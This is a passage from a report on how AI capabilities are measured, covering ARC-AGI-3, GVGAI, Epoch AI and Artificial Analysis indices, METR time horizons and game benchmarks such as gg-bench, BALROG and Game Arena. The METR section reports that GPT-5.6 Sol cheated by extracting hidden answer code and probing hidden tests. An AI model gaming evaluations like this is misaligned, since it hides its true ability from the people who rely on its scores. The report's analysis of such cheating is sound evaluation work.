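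The squared penalty makes middling scores hard to interpret. A slow system that completes every game but always takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%, and so does one that plays a quarter of the games perfectly and fails the rest. The Foundation replies that without squaring, the slow system would score 50%, which is too much for such inefficient play. This is a good reason for a steep penalty, but the total would be more informative if the share of levels completed always appeared next to it. The problem disappears near 100%, because a system must complete almost everything to score that high.

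Counting only actions also favours a player that can think for a long time without lowering its score. The Foundation reports the price of each run separately, and humans are still much cheaper. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while the Foundation's human players cost around $20 per game, based on the roughly nine games per session that it reports.

A further complaint is that people and models played under different instructions and conditions. The Decoder warned in March that the two were not measured on the same scale. Some of the differences favour people:

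- They saw a coloured picture, while models received numbers. The Foundation can answer that Opus 4.6 played TR87 well from the same numbers.
- They played several games in one session and could get used to the format. A model's notes last for only one game.
- They had up to 30 minutes for a game, while official runs end after too many actions on a level.

Other differences favour models. The prompt told them that they were playing a game and should win, whereas participants had no instructions specific to the games. The models' training data may also have included material about ARC-AGI-3. Neither models nor participants were given a strong reason to limit their actions, since the launch prompt did not mention efficiency and participants earned their bonus for solving a game, however many actions they took. The rewording of the prompt matters more for comparisons over time, because part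 of the improvement after the spring may come from telling models more clearly that they could keep notes.

### How the design compares with GVGAI

ARC-AGI-3 shares GVGAI's central idea of testing a player on hidden grid games without telling it the rules. The details differ considerably.

| | GVGAI | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and goal | Hidden | Hidden |
| What the player receives | In the planning track, objects with type numbers and the current score | Coloured cells |
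| Simulator | Planning track only | None |
| Limit during play | 40 milliseconds per move in the planning track | About five times the human number of actions |
| Practice | 1 second to prepare for planning, or 5 minutes on three levels for learning in 2017 | None, so exploration counts towards the score |
| Levels | Five | At least six, played in order |
| Hidden games | New sets for each event | 110, in two fixed groups |
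| Number of moves | Used to separate equal results | Central to the score |
| Reference | The other entrants | People |

The learning track is more similar to ARC-AGI-3, but its programs could still practise before the organisers scored them. ARC-AGI-3 has no unscored practice period, so every experiment counts against the player's score. In 2011, Schaul and colleagues had instead recommended letting agents explore without being scored before a scored phase. Their approach measures how well an agent plays after learning, while ARC-AGI-3 also measures how much trial and error the learning took.

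GVGAI's points only ranked entrants against one another. ARC-AGI-3 measures models against a human reference, so its scores can also show whether the whole field has improved from one year to the next. However, GVGAI used new games for each event, while the Foundation tests successive models on the same 55 semi-private games.

Despite these similarities, the evidence suggests that the Foundation largely reinvented the format rather than inheriting it. None of the 23 references in *ARC-AGI-3* is a paper about GVGAI, General Game Playing or the Atari suite. The only work on game-playing programs it cites from before ARC is the 2016 AlphaGo paper, as an example of success through memorisation. The scoring formula adapts Success weighted by Path Length, a robotics measure of whether a robot reaches its destination and how direct a route it takes. The Foundation built its own engine and games,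 and its credits include none of the organisers who wrote the GVGAI survey. The one link is indirect, through a reference to Chollet's 2019 paper, which discusses GVGAI.

GVGAI's organisers met the need for new material by writing more games in the same format, while the Foundation introduces a new format when models do well on the old one. According to Faisal, it plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027 to test whether systems can come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. Case and Danger describe its subject as "open-ended innovation". That will be harder to score than a game, where the examiners decide in advance what counts as winning.

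## Breadth and depth: many tasks against long tasks

The final score in ARC-AGI-3 is an average over all its games, so a system can make up for failing one game by doing well on another. The organisers of General Video Game AI (GVGAI) limited this by awarding points for a program's rank in each game. People who test language models face the same choice when they combine results. They also have to divide their effort between many different tasks (breadth) and a few tasks that would each take a person hours or days (depth).

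### How ranking points rewarded steady play

GVGAI awarded points to the top ten programs in each game, with 25, 18 and 15 for the first three and 1 for tenth place. A program that came second in all ten games of a set earned 180 points, five more than a program that won seven games and finished outside the top ten in the other three.

The rule mainly punished outright failure. Among the leaders it slightly favoured uneven results, since five first places and five third places together earned 200 points, while ten second places earned 180.

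Perez-Liebana and colleagues' list of winners fits this incentive. Programs that switched methods according to the game, as YOLOBOT did, won five of the eight single-player planning contests from 2014 to 2018. They might also have won under a plain average, so the list doesn't prove that they won because of the points system.

A small example shows how much the choice of rule matters. Two systems take four tasks, each scored from 0 to 100.

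| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Mean | Tasks above 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 90 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 2 |
| System B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 4 |

A and B have the same mean and median, but if passing requires a score above 40, A fails half the tasks. How the two compare on tasks passed depends on where the examiner sets the threshold. At 60, A would still pass two tasks and B would pass none.

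GVGAI's points need no threshold, but they depend on which other programs enter. Suppose three more programs each score 30 on every task. B then beats A by 86 points to 70, because A finishes last on two tasks. If those three programs score 70 instead, A beats B by 70 to 44, although neither A nor B has changed.

### Two combined indices for language models

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to its *Included benchmarks* page, the index draws on 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models. The benchmarks include MMLU, SuperGLUE, the first two ARC-AGI tests, chess puzzles and several tests in which a model operates a computer.

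Most models have taken only some of these tests, so a plain average would favour a model that had taken only easy ones. Epoch AI therefore uses a method from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the calculation uses only the scores to jointly estimate each model's capability, each benchmark's difficulty, and how steeply scores on each benchmark rise with capability. A benchmark counts as difficult if models that do well elsewhere do badly on it. A model's expected score is 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty matches its capability.

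The steepness matters because it determines how well a benchmark separates similar models. ARC-AGI and a machine learning test called WeirdML are about equally difficult on Epoch AI's scale. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs to gain about 13 index points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating two models whose ability is near its difficulty, while WeirdML distinguishes models over a wider range.

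This approach also makes saturated benchmarks useful. SuperGLUE can't separate the best models of 2026, but it still helps to place older models on the same scale as newer ones. Epoch AI fixes the scale, which has no maximum, by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, presents the method as a way to forecast progress and detect sudden accelerations. GVGAI's points could not have been used this way because they compared only the entrants at one event.

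The choice of benchmarks affects the index, even though Epoch AI does not set the weights by hand. At least eight of the 59 entries are mathematics tests, so mathematics probably affects the index more than a subject with one or two entries. A model needs only four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify, and these can all come from the same field.

The company Artificial Analysis takes a simpler approach. It runs every model on the same nine evaluations and calculates a weighted average. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives these weights for version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index:

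| Category | Evaluations and their share of the index |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work, 25% | Business projects (15%), workflows across office software (5%), questions on long documents (5%) |
| Coding, 25% | Changes to open-source software (15%), Terminal-Bench 4.0 (10%) |
| Science, 25% | Terminal-Bench-Science (15%), research problems in physics (10%) |
| General, 25% | Factual recall, including how often the model makes things up (15%), difficult academic questions (10%) |

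At least 45% of this index comes from tasks in which the model takes many actions. The weights are a judgement about what matters, and other users may need different ones. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indices for individual professions. In the finance and accounting index, multi-step knowledge work counts for 30% and business knowledge for 25%.

The evaluation of business projects deals with the main weakness of GVGAI's points. Language models judge pairs of submissions, and Artificial Analysis combines these comparisons with pass-or-fail checks into an Elo rating, as used in chess. It ties the scale to GPT-5.5 and freezes each new model's rating for the index when it adds the model, so the rating doesn't fall just because stronger models arrive later.

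### What an average hides

The AI researcher Raschka reports on his website that Mistral Large 4 scored 26.0 overall on the index, with 40.6 in knowledge work and 13.0 in science. A model that scored 26 in every category would have had the same overall score but twice the science score.

A similar problem affects the Epoch index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee compares Astra with Claude Fable 5.1. Astra led overall, 166 to 164, but trailed in software engineering, 164 to 167. The overall ranking would have misled someone choosing a model for programming, though the differences are small.

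Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that a highly specialised model may score low on the index even if it is very capable in its field. It also warns that the index overestimates the capabilities of models that developers have optimised for particular benchmarks.

Some of Artificial Analysis's evaluations apply a stricter rule, but only within a task. In the long-document test, an answer must meet every criterion to pass. In the office software test, a model scores zero on a task if it does something the task forbids, no matter how much of the work it has completed. Neither index has a similar rule across fields, so a model that fails at science can still rank well.

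### How tests of long tasks work

In an agentic evaluation, a model takes many actions in an environment such as a terminal, a browser or a game. The table compares two tests of computer use with the time horizons published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

| | Terminal-Bench | OSWorld | METR's time horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model receives | A written task and a command line | A written task and a view of a desktop | A written task and software tools |
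| What it may do | Run commands and edit files | Use the mouse and keyboard | Work over many steps, within limits on time and text |
| How examiners check success | Automatic tests | Scripts that inspect the result | Automatic scoring, plus human review of suspected cheating |
| How people set the scale | The score includes no human result | Their success rate gives a comparison | Their working time measures each task's difficulty |

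In Terminal-Bench, the model types commands into a computer, reads the output and decides what to do next. It might repair a program, run it, see an error and try another repair. A set of tests then checks the result, and the model passes or fails the task. Version 4.0 has only 66 tasks, so each one accounts for 1.5 percentage points of the score. Artificial Analysis runs each task three times.

OSWorld 2.0 is the successor to a 2024 test of whether models can use ordinary desktop programs. In the original, a model might have to edit a spreadsheet or change a browser setting, and a script then checked the file or setting. People completed about 72% of the original tasks. Epoch AI includes both versions in its index.

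METR's measure is more unusual, because it uses a length of time to express the difficulty of the tasks a model can do. METR explains the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR pays skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the task as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the model. It then averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks, it uses experts' estimates instead.

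METR first chooses a suitable harness for a model on a small set of practice tasks, then tests the model on a separate, larger set. This resembles the division between tuning games and test games in the Arcade Learning Environment. The model attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve that predicts how the model's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

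A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes tasks several times faster than a person, so the two hours don't measure how long it works. Its chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks and isn't 50% on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

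METR also excludes tasks that are long only because they repeat a short task. It counts solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its example of a truly long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

### METR's results in 2026 and the ceiling of its scale

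In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports METR estimates of about four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and three hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy." The interval was so wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving few that could show the limit of its ability.

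In January 2026, METR (2026) tried to raise the upper limit of what its tasks could measure by increasing the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, though it had measured human times for only five of them. In a progress report the next month, METR (2026) described the larger suite as "now nearly saturated". In May, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

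This is a form of saturation, but with a different cause than in Atari, where agents had no games left to pass. METR could always write longer tasks, but someone has to do a task to find out how long it takes. Timing one attempt at a 16-hour task takes a skilled person two working days, so depth is expensive to measure and there are few very long tasks.

The steps on the scale are also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for the systems as tasks that take 30. Raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases, so a steady rate of doubling doesn't necessarily mean steady progress.

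Another problem arose in June, when METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. METR detected such attempts more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it added code to its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. A model answering MMLU can only pick a letter, so it cannot cheat in these ways. Giving a model a computer makes the test more realistic but also lets the model interfere with the scoring.

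METR has since broadened its testing. In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented an updated suite with longer, more open-ended tasks.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Some other abilities continued to improve exponentially.

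### What these tests keep from games

Terminal-Bench, OSWorld and METR's tasks restore the interaction that text suites left out. A model acts, sees what happens and can correct its mistakes. Evaluators can also score the result automatically and reset the environment, as they could with the Atari emulator. But programmers have long used automatic tests and disposable copies of a computer, so these similarities don't show that the designers borrowed from games.

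METR writes its tasks to be well specified, with clear criteria for success, whereas a player of a GVGAI game had to discover the rules, such as what the objects did. A language model has also read a great deal about command lines and programming languages during pretraining, so it knows how the environment works even if it does not know how to solve the task.

METR's tasks also vary less in kind than the games in ARC-AGI-3, whose studio rejects games that are too similar to one another. METR draws mainly on three related technical fields because it wants to measure how difficult a task a model can complete in them.

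Some ordinary features of games are also rare or absent in METR's tasks. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* repeats METR's own published list of differences between its tasks and real work. The tasks involve no other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. General Game Playing had opponents, and ARC-AGI-3 limits the number of actions and, in some games, lives. In these respects, a simple game can be closer to real work than a realistic programming task.

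Resetting the environment can also make a long task shorter than it looks. Artificial Analysis's business projects each cover several weeks of work, with thousands of source files, and a model may take up to 500 turns on one task. But the model does each task in a separate run, without its earlier submissions. For a later week, it may receive the same prepared files as every other model. This makes the comparison fairer, but a mistake the model makes in the first week doesn't affect its later work.

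### Does training on similar environments repeat the Atari pattern?

Atari agents practised on the same games that researchers used to score them. Agentic tasks with automatic tests can also serve for both training and evaluation. The developer has the model attempt a task repeatedly, resetting the environment each time, and rewards the attempts that pass. According to Newsroom America, this kind of reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers, but it is harder to use where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm.

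Recent results follow that division. In METR's updated tests, models were weaker at judgement than at coding. METR also reports that models do substantially worse when people assess their work as a whole than when an automatic test scores it. This would be expected if models had mostly learned to pass automatic tests. The evidence is not conclusive, because judgement may be harder to learn, and pretraining already supplies a lot of text about programming.

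Both game-playing agents and language models have also cheated. In the Atari game Bank Heist, Rainbow-IQN learned to collect a reappearing bonus instead of playing the game as intended. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to find hidden answers, which raised its score without it doing the task. Training that rewards models for passing tests could encourage cheating, though METR points out that the wording of the prompt also affects how often a model cheats.

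Training data and tests can also come from the same companies. GDPx is a benchmark of professional work that the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), 14 start-ups that sell training data to AI companies wrote its tasks. If these start-ups write training tasks in the same style, models that practice on them could score higher on GDPx even if the test stays secret. Nothing suggests that the start-ups have sold the test tasks.

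The comparison with Atari probably has limits. Agent57 trained a separate network for each game, whereas the same language model writes software, solves mathematics problems and operates a desktop. Training in many varied environments can also teach skills that carry over to new ones, as practice on thousands of CoinRun levels did.

Evidence from outside public benchmarks supports the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks inside the company without help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The tasks came from the company's daily work, so optimising for a public test would not explain the improvement. But OpenAI was measuring its own models, and its research is largely the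 kind of technical work that suits training with automatic rewards.

The Atari pattern seems to have returned in a weaker form. Models improve fastest where developers can reward them automatically, but what they learn is useful well beyond a fixed list of tasks. Outsiders can't easily judge how far it extends, because laboratories publish little about their training environments.

### Long useful tasks or a wider range?

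The case for depth is that many valuable jobs can't be divided into short questions. A model that answers 1,000 separate programming questions correctly may still lose track of its own changes halfway through a large project. A test of short tasks won't reveal this, however many it contains. And a user who needs only the first two tasks in the earlier example should choose system A, because its failures on the other two don't affect that user.

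In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) make an economic version of this argument. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where advanced models pay off most, so they think it is a mistake to build a benchmark that represents the whole economy. GDPx covers 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law, and leaves out others such as insurance. Its tasks have an eight-hour time limit, and the best model completed only 12% of them.

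Tamindir's account of the results also shows why depth in one field isn't enough. The models tested were some of the strongest available, and some do very well on long software tasks, but every model scored zero in law and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. SemiAnalysis believes that part of the low total came from safety filters, which reduced the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Even a deep test's ranking depends on which fields it includes. Astra moves from third place to first if cybersecurity, biology and alignment, the three fields where the filters intervened, are left out.

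METR agrees that its horizons don't carry over directly to other work. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the horizons differed. It expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so a model with a 12-hour horizon in software might have a horizon of minutes on other kinds of tasks.

Even within one field, length is only part of what makes a task hard. In OpenAI's data, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. That is a gap of 54 percentage points, compared with 11 points between two-to-four-hour tasks and four-to-eight-hour ones.

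Success also depends on how messy a task is. Witkin points out that in METR's original study, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the longer tasks. METR considered that half more like real work. The study covered models up to early 2025, so the figure is out of date, but models may still do worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between benchmark results and real work remains very large. He estimates that AI models reach 80% success on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from benchmarks give horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. His comparison is rough, because he adjusted OpenAI's figures and compared them with an extrapolation rather than a measured horizon. METR's human times also come from people new to the project, and Naam cites an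 estimate that an expert who knows the work might be up to ten times as fast. That would explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

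## Games as tests of language models

Terminal-Bench, OSWorld and METR's tasks were designed to resemble work. Other researchers went back to games, which are cheap to run and easy to score. ARC-AGI-3 is the best known of these projects, but some others reuse the old contests more directly or obtain games in new ways.

### GVGAI's arcade games as text

*GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) adapts the General Video Game AI (GVGAI) contest for language models. It runs on the contest's software and uses 118 of its games. Two of the benchmark's developers, Liu and Togelius, had helped write the survey of the original contest.

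The software draws each level as a grid of text symbols, with a different symbol for each type of object. It also translates the game's formal description into English, for example that the player's character picks up a key by touching it. The prompt contains these rules, the current grid, a list of what the symbols stand for, the player's position and the available actions. The model replies with one action, the game carries it out, and the model receives a new prompt. Each step uses about 5,000 tokens, or 8,000 with a reasoning model. By default, the prompt omits all earlier moves.

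Unlike an entrant in GVGAI's planning track, the model can read the rules but has no simulator for trying out moves. The benchmark is closer to General Game Playing (GGP) because it provides the rules, so it doesn't test whether a model can discover how a game works.

Besides wins and rewards, Li and colleagues introduced two measures:

- The meaningful step ratio is the share of actions that change the score or something visible on the grid. Moves that cancel each other within four steps don't count.
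- Step efficiency is 1 − (average steps in won games / most steps in any run on that level). If a model wins in 50 steps on average and the longest run took 200, its step efficiency is 0.75.

The overall score is harder to interpret than the win rate. It is an equally weighted average of the meaningful step ratio, the reward, the win rate and a measure that favours short games, so models get some credit for steps that don't lead to a win. In Bomberman, 86% of GPT-4o-mini's steps were meaningful, but it never won.

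GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, won about 10% of its games across the whole suite and never won on 477 of 540 levels. Li and colleagues then compared nine models on six games, with 25 attempts per game, and ran older GVGAI programs on the same games. The table shows some of the win rates in percent, with the plain average in the last column.

| Player | Aliens | Boulder Dash | Escape | Sokoban, human-made levels | Sokoban, generated levels | Zelda | Average |
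|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80 | 0 | 96 | 4 | 68 | 76 | 54 |
| o3-mini | 80 | 0 | 44 | 0 | 52 | 72 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-R3.2 | 28 | 0 | 60 | 24 | 56 | 64 | 39 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| OLETS (planning) | 100 | 56 | 68 | 0 | 24 | 76 | 54 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 100 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 24 | 32 |
| DQN (learning) | 56 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model from Google, tied on average with OLETS, the search program that won the 2014 contest, and two other reasoning models beat plain tree search. These averages don't support Li and colleagues' claim that the search programs performed best overall. The search programs did have one clear advantage in Boulder Dash, where falling rocks can trap a player who digs in the wrong order, and no language model won a single game. Gemini would not have won the contest itself,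 because a reasoning model couldn't have answered within the 40 milliseconds allowed for each move.

### Turning written rules into a program

A language model can also write a simulator and leave the choice of moves to a search program. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, took this approach at Google DeepMind. Their system works in three steps:

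1. It plays a few games at random and records every position, move and reward.
2. A language model reads the rules in ordinary English, together with these records, and writes the game as a Python program. Automatic tests check whether the program predicts each recorded step correctly. If a test fails, the model receives the error message and revises the program, until every test passes or the budget runs out.
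3. Monte Carlo tree search uses the finished program to choose moves.

According to *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026), the program must apply a move, list the legal moves, identify whose turn it is, calculate the payoffs and work out what each player can see. The language model also writes several functions that estimate how good a position is, and a tournament between them determines which one the search uses.

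Card games need an extra function because a player can't see the opponents' hands. This function guesses a sequence of deals and moves that would explain everything the player has seen, and the game program replays the sequence to check that it does. In the harder version of the task, the practice records also leave out the hidden cards, so the language model has to write both the game program and the guessing function from one player's view.

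Lehrach and colleagues tested the system on ten games, half of them with hidden information. They invented four of the games so that no model could have read about them. The system matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its own moves, in nine games. This is a fairly low standard, since language models of the time played games poorly, as Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, acknowledged in August 2025. Still, the result shows that a language model can handle GGP's central task, playing a new game from its written rules, without anyone first translating the rules into formal logic.

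*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reproduces the advantage over direct play in tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, but finds that accuracy on randomly played games doesn't guarantee that a program is good enough to play with. One reason is that the tests can miss rare rules. If a rule comes into effect in one random game out of 1,000 and the tests are based on five games, there is a 99.5% chance that they never involve the rule, so a program without it would probably pass. Tree search would then plan for a slightly different game, and a good opponent could exploit the mistake.

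Zeng and colleagues' Schema harness gives the model a harder version of this task on ARC-AGI-3, where the model has to infer the rules from the results of its own moves.

### Games written by a language model

Pell wanted a generator to supply new games, and GVGAI's organisers wrote theirs by hand. In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the games. Their benchmark, gg-bench, is based on the observation that a model can write a game it can't play well.

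OpenAI's o1 wrote 1,000 rulebooks for two-player games and a program for each, at a total cost of $1,162. In one of the games, Prime Claim, players take turns claiming the numbers from 1 to 25. A prime number adds its value to the player's score. Any other number also adds its value, but gives the opponent points for its factors.

Verma and colleagues also needed an opponent for each game. They trained a neural network on each one by having it play against itself for a million steps, and added a simple form of tree search when it played. They then matched versions saved at different stages of training against each other. A game stayed in the benchmark only if one version beat another at least 80% of the time, and the losing version became the language models' opponent, so every opponent was beatable. After this check and several others for faulty programs, 126 games remained.

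Each language model played 30 matches of every game. It received the rules, the current position and a list of legal moves.

| Model | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| o1 | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33% |
| o3-mini | 31% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7% |

The three reasoning models did much better than the rest. The differences among the three are too small to mean much, and o1 may have had a slight advantage because it wrote the games. The trained versions that beat the benchmark's opponents won 91% of the time on average, so scores well above 36% were possible. There is no human score for comparison.

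Verma and colleagues expect the benchmark to last because a stronger model can write harder games when current models master the existing ones. They support this with a small experiment in which GPT-4o also wrote 1,000 games. Only ten passed the checks, and eight were nearly identical to tic-tac-toe. o1's games were more varied, but a generated game can still be an old one under a new name. One example is Isolation, in which players take turns claiming squares on a line, never next to a claimed square, until someone cannot move. Mathematicians know this as a form of Dawson's Chess and analysed it decades ago.

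### Games adapted from the App Store

In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) started from games that people already enjoy. They collected popular titles from Apple's App Store in 15 countries and from Steam, a store for computer games, and kept those with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. A language model then judged which of these would work as short, scored browser games, leaving 100.

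Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a new version of each game, controlled only by the keyboard. The researchers played these versions and told the model what to fix, which took about five rounds and half an hour per game. In a separate study, people rated the new versions as playing very similarly to the originals. Ten of the games are public and 90 are private.

The researchers recruited 106 people online, and each played ten games for two minutes apiece. Seven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also got two minutes of game time. Since models are too slow to play live, the game paused every second while the model looked at recent screenshots, updated its notes and chose its next actions.

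The best model scored 8.5% of the human median. This figure is a geometric mean, which Ying and colleagues chose so that a few very high scores would not dominate it. They multiply the 100 scores together and take the hundredth root. A single zero would make the result zero, so they first raise every score below 1% to 1%.

That choice has a large effect. The models achieved less than 1% of the human score on 30 to 40% of the games, and mostly 10 to 30% on the rest. Suppose a model gets the minimum on a third of the games and 25% on the others:

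- The geometric mean is 1^(1/3) × 25^(2/3), or about 8.5%.
- An ordinary average is about 17%.
- If the minimum were 0.1% and the failed games scored that low, the geometric mean would be about 4%.

People were far ahead on all three figures, but the size of the gap depends on the formula. The test also couldn't rank the top six models, because the differences among them were not statistically significant.

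The models did worst on games that require memory, planning or working out how the game behaves. Slow reactions explain little of the gap, since results were similar for puzzles and other games that need little quick movement.

### NetHack and other games for learning programs

*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) collected six environments that reinforcement learning researchers were already using. In the easiest, BabyAI, the player carries out instructions such as going to a ball and picking up a key. In Baba Is AI, the player changes the rules by pushing words around. The hardest is NetHack, a dungeon game that takes people years to master. A winning game can last hundreds of thousands of steps, and every game has a new dungeon.

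Deep reinforcement learning had already performed poorly on NetHack. In the NetHack Challenge, a contest at the 2021 NeurIPS conference, hand-written programs beat neural networks by a wide margin, and no entry came close to finishing the game.

Language models did badly at NetHack too. The best of those tested in 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 1.5% progress on a measure that Paglieri and colleagues devised because NetHack's score doesn't reflect how far a player has got. Across all six environments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with 32.6%, ahead of GPT-4o with 32.3%.

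The NetHack games revealed what Paglieri and colleagues call a "knowing-doing gap". When asked, GPT-4o correctly answered that eating rotten food in NetHack is very dangerous, but during play it often died from eating it. A written exam on NetHack would have overestimated how well GPT-4o could play.

### Kaggle Game Arena

In August 2025 Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for data science competitions, launched Game Arena, where language models play games against each other. It began with a chess exhibition between eight models. OpenAI's o3 won all three of its matches 4–0, including the final against xAI's Grok 4 (Chessdom, *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess*).

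The official ranking comes from many more games between every pair of models, not from the exhibition. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* promised over 100 games per pair, but Chessdom later quoted the organisers as saying "40+". The models received the game as text, could not use other software and had to avoid illegal moves on their own.

The Arena added Werewolf and poker in February 2026. Werewolf is a conversation game in which the villagers try to identify the few players who are secretly werewolves. Kelly (2026) reports in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in both chess and Werewolf at that time. Kelly, a product manager at Google DeepMind, calls the platform independent, but Google owns it and made the two leading models. The public rules and easily checked games limit the scope for favouritism,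 but Google still chooses which games to include.

Kelly also cites the models' written reasoning about chess, which mentions pawn structure and king safety, as a sign of strategic thinking. This is weak evidence, because a model trained on chess books would probably use these terms whether or not they influenced its move.

### What can distort a game score

Language models are trained on a lot of text about famous games. Verma and colleagues point out that the announcements of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro both emphasised how well the models played Pokémon Red, and presented it as a test on unfamiliar material. The game came out in 1996, and players have published guides to it ever since. Training on text about a game doesn't guarantee good play, as GPT-4o's results in NetHack showed, but it makes a good result harder to interpret. The new games in gg-bench and the private ones in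 AI GameStore reduce the problem, though the games that AI GameStore adapts are popular enough to have guides of their own.

Low scores can also mislead, because a model may fail for reasons unrelated to its planning. In BALROG, Gemini models completed no TextWorld tasks because Google's safety filter wrongly flagged the prompts, which lowered their overall average. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 did worse when they received a picture in addition to the text description. The picture removed no information, so the drop must come from how the models handled images. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about equally well either way.

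GVGAI-LLM uses grids of text symbols instead of pictures, but models make other errors when reading them. Some models confused up and down. Others treated their character as missing after it picked up a key, because its symbol had changed. In games they lost, models walked into walls for an average of 137 steps in a row, compared with 14 in games they won. Li and colleagues attribute this to poor spatial reasoning, but the default prompt doesn't show the model that it has just tried the same move and failed. When they gave six models a record of earlier moves, the results were mixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's win rate in Aliens rose from 16% to 64%, while o3-mini's win rate in Zelda fell from 72% to 40%. None of the changes remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Lack of memory may therefore explain some of the failures, but clearly not all.

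The tests also use different yardsticks.

| Test | What the model receives | What the main score compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| GVGAI-LLM | Rules and a grid of characters | Winning the level |
| gg-bench | Rules, current position and legal moves | A trained opponent |
| AI GameStore | Description, screenshots and its own notes | The median human player |
| BALROG | Rules and the last 16 observations | Completing the game |
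| Game Arena chess | Text, without other software | Other language models |

A chess rating in Game Arena is purely relative, as GVGAI's points were. Under the Elo system, a model rated d points above its opponent should on average score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76. Only the difference between the ratings matters. When Hassabis announced the Arena, he called it an "objective & evergreen benchmark" that gets harder as the models improve, as quoted in *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* (2025). The ranking can indeed never reach a ceiling, but it can't show how much the whole field has improved unless some of the opponents stay the same. A fixed chess program or a group of rated human players would solve this.

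### Do game scores predict useful work?

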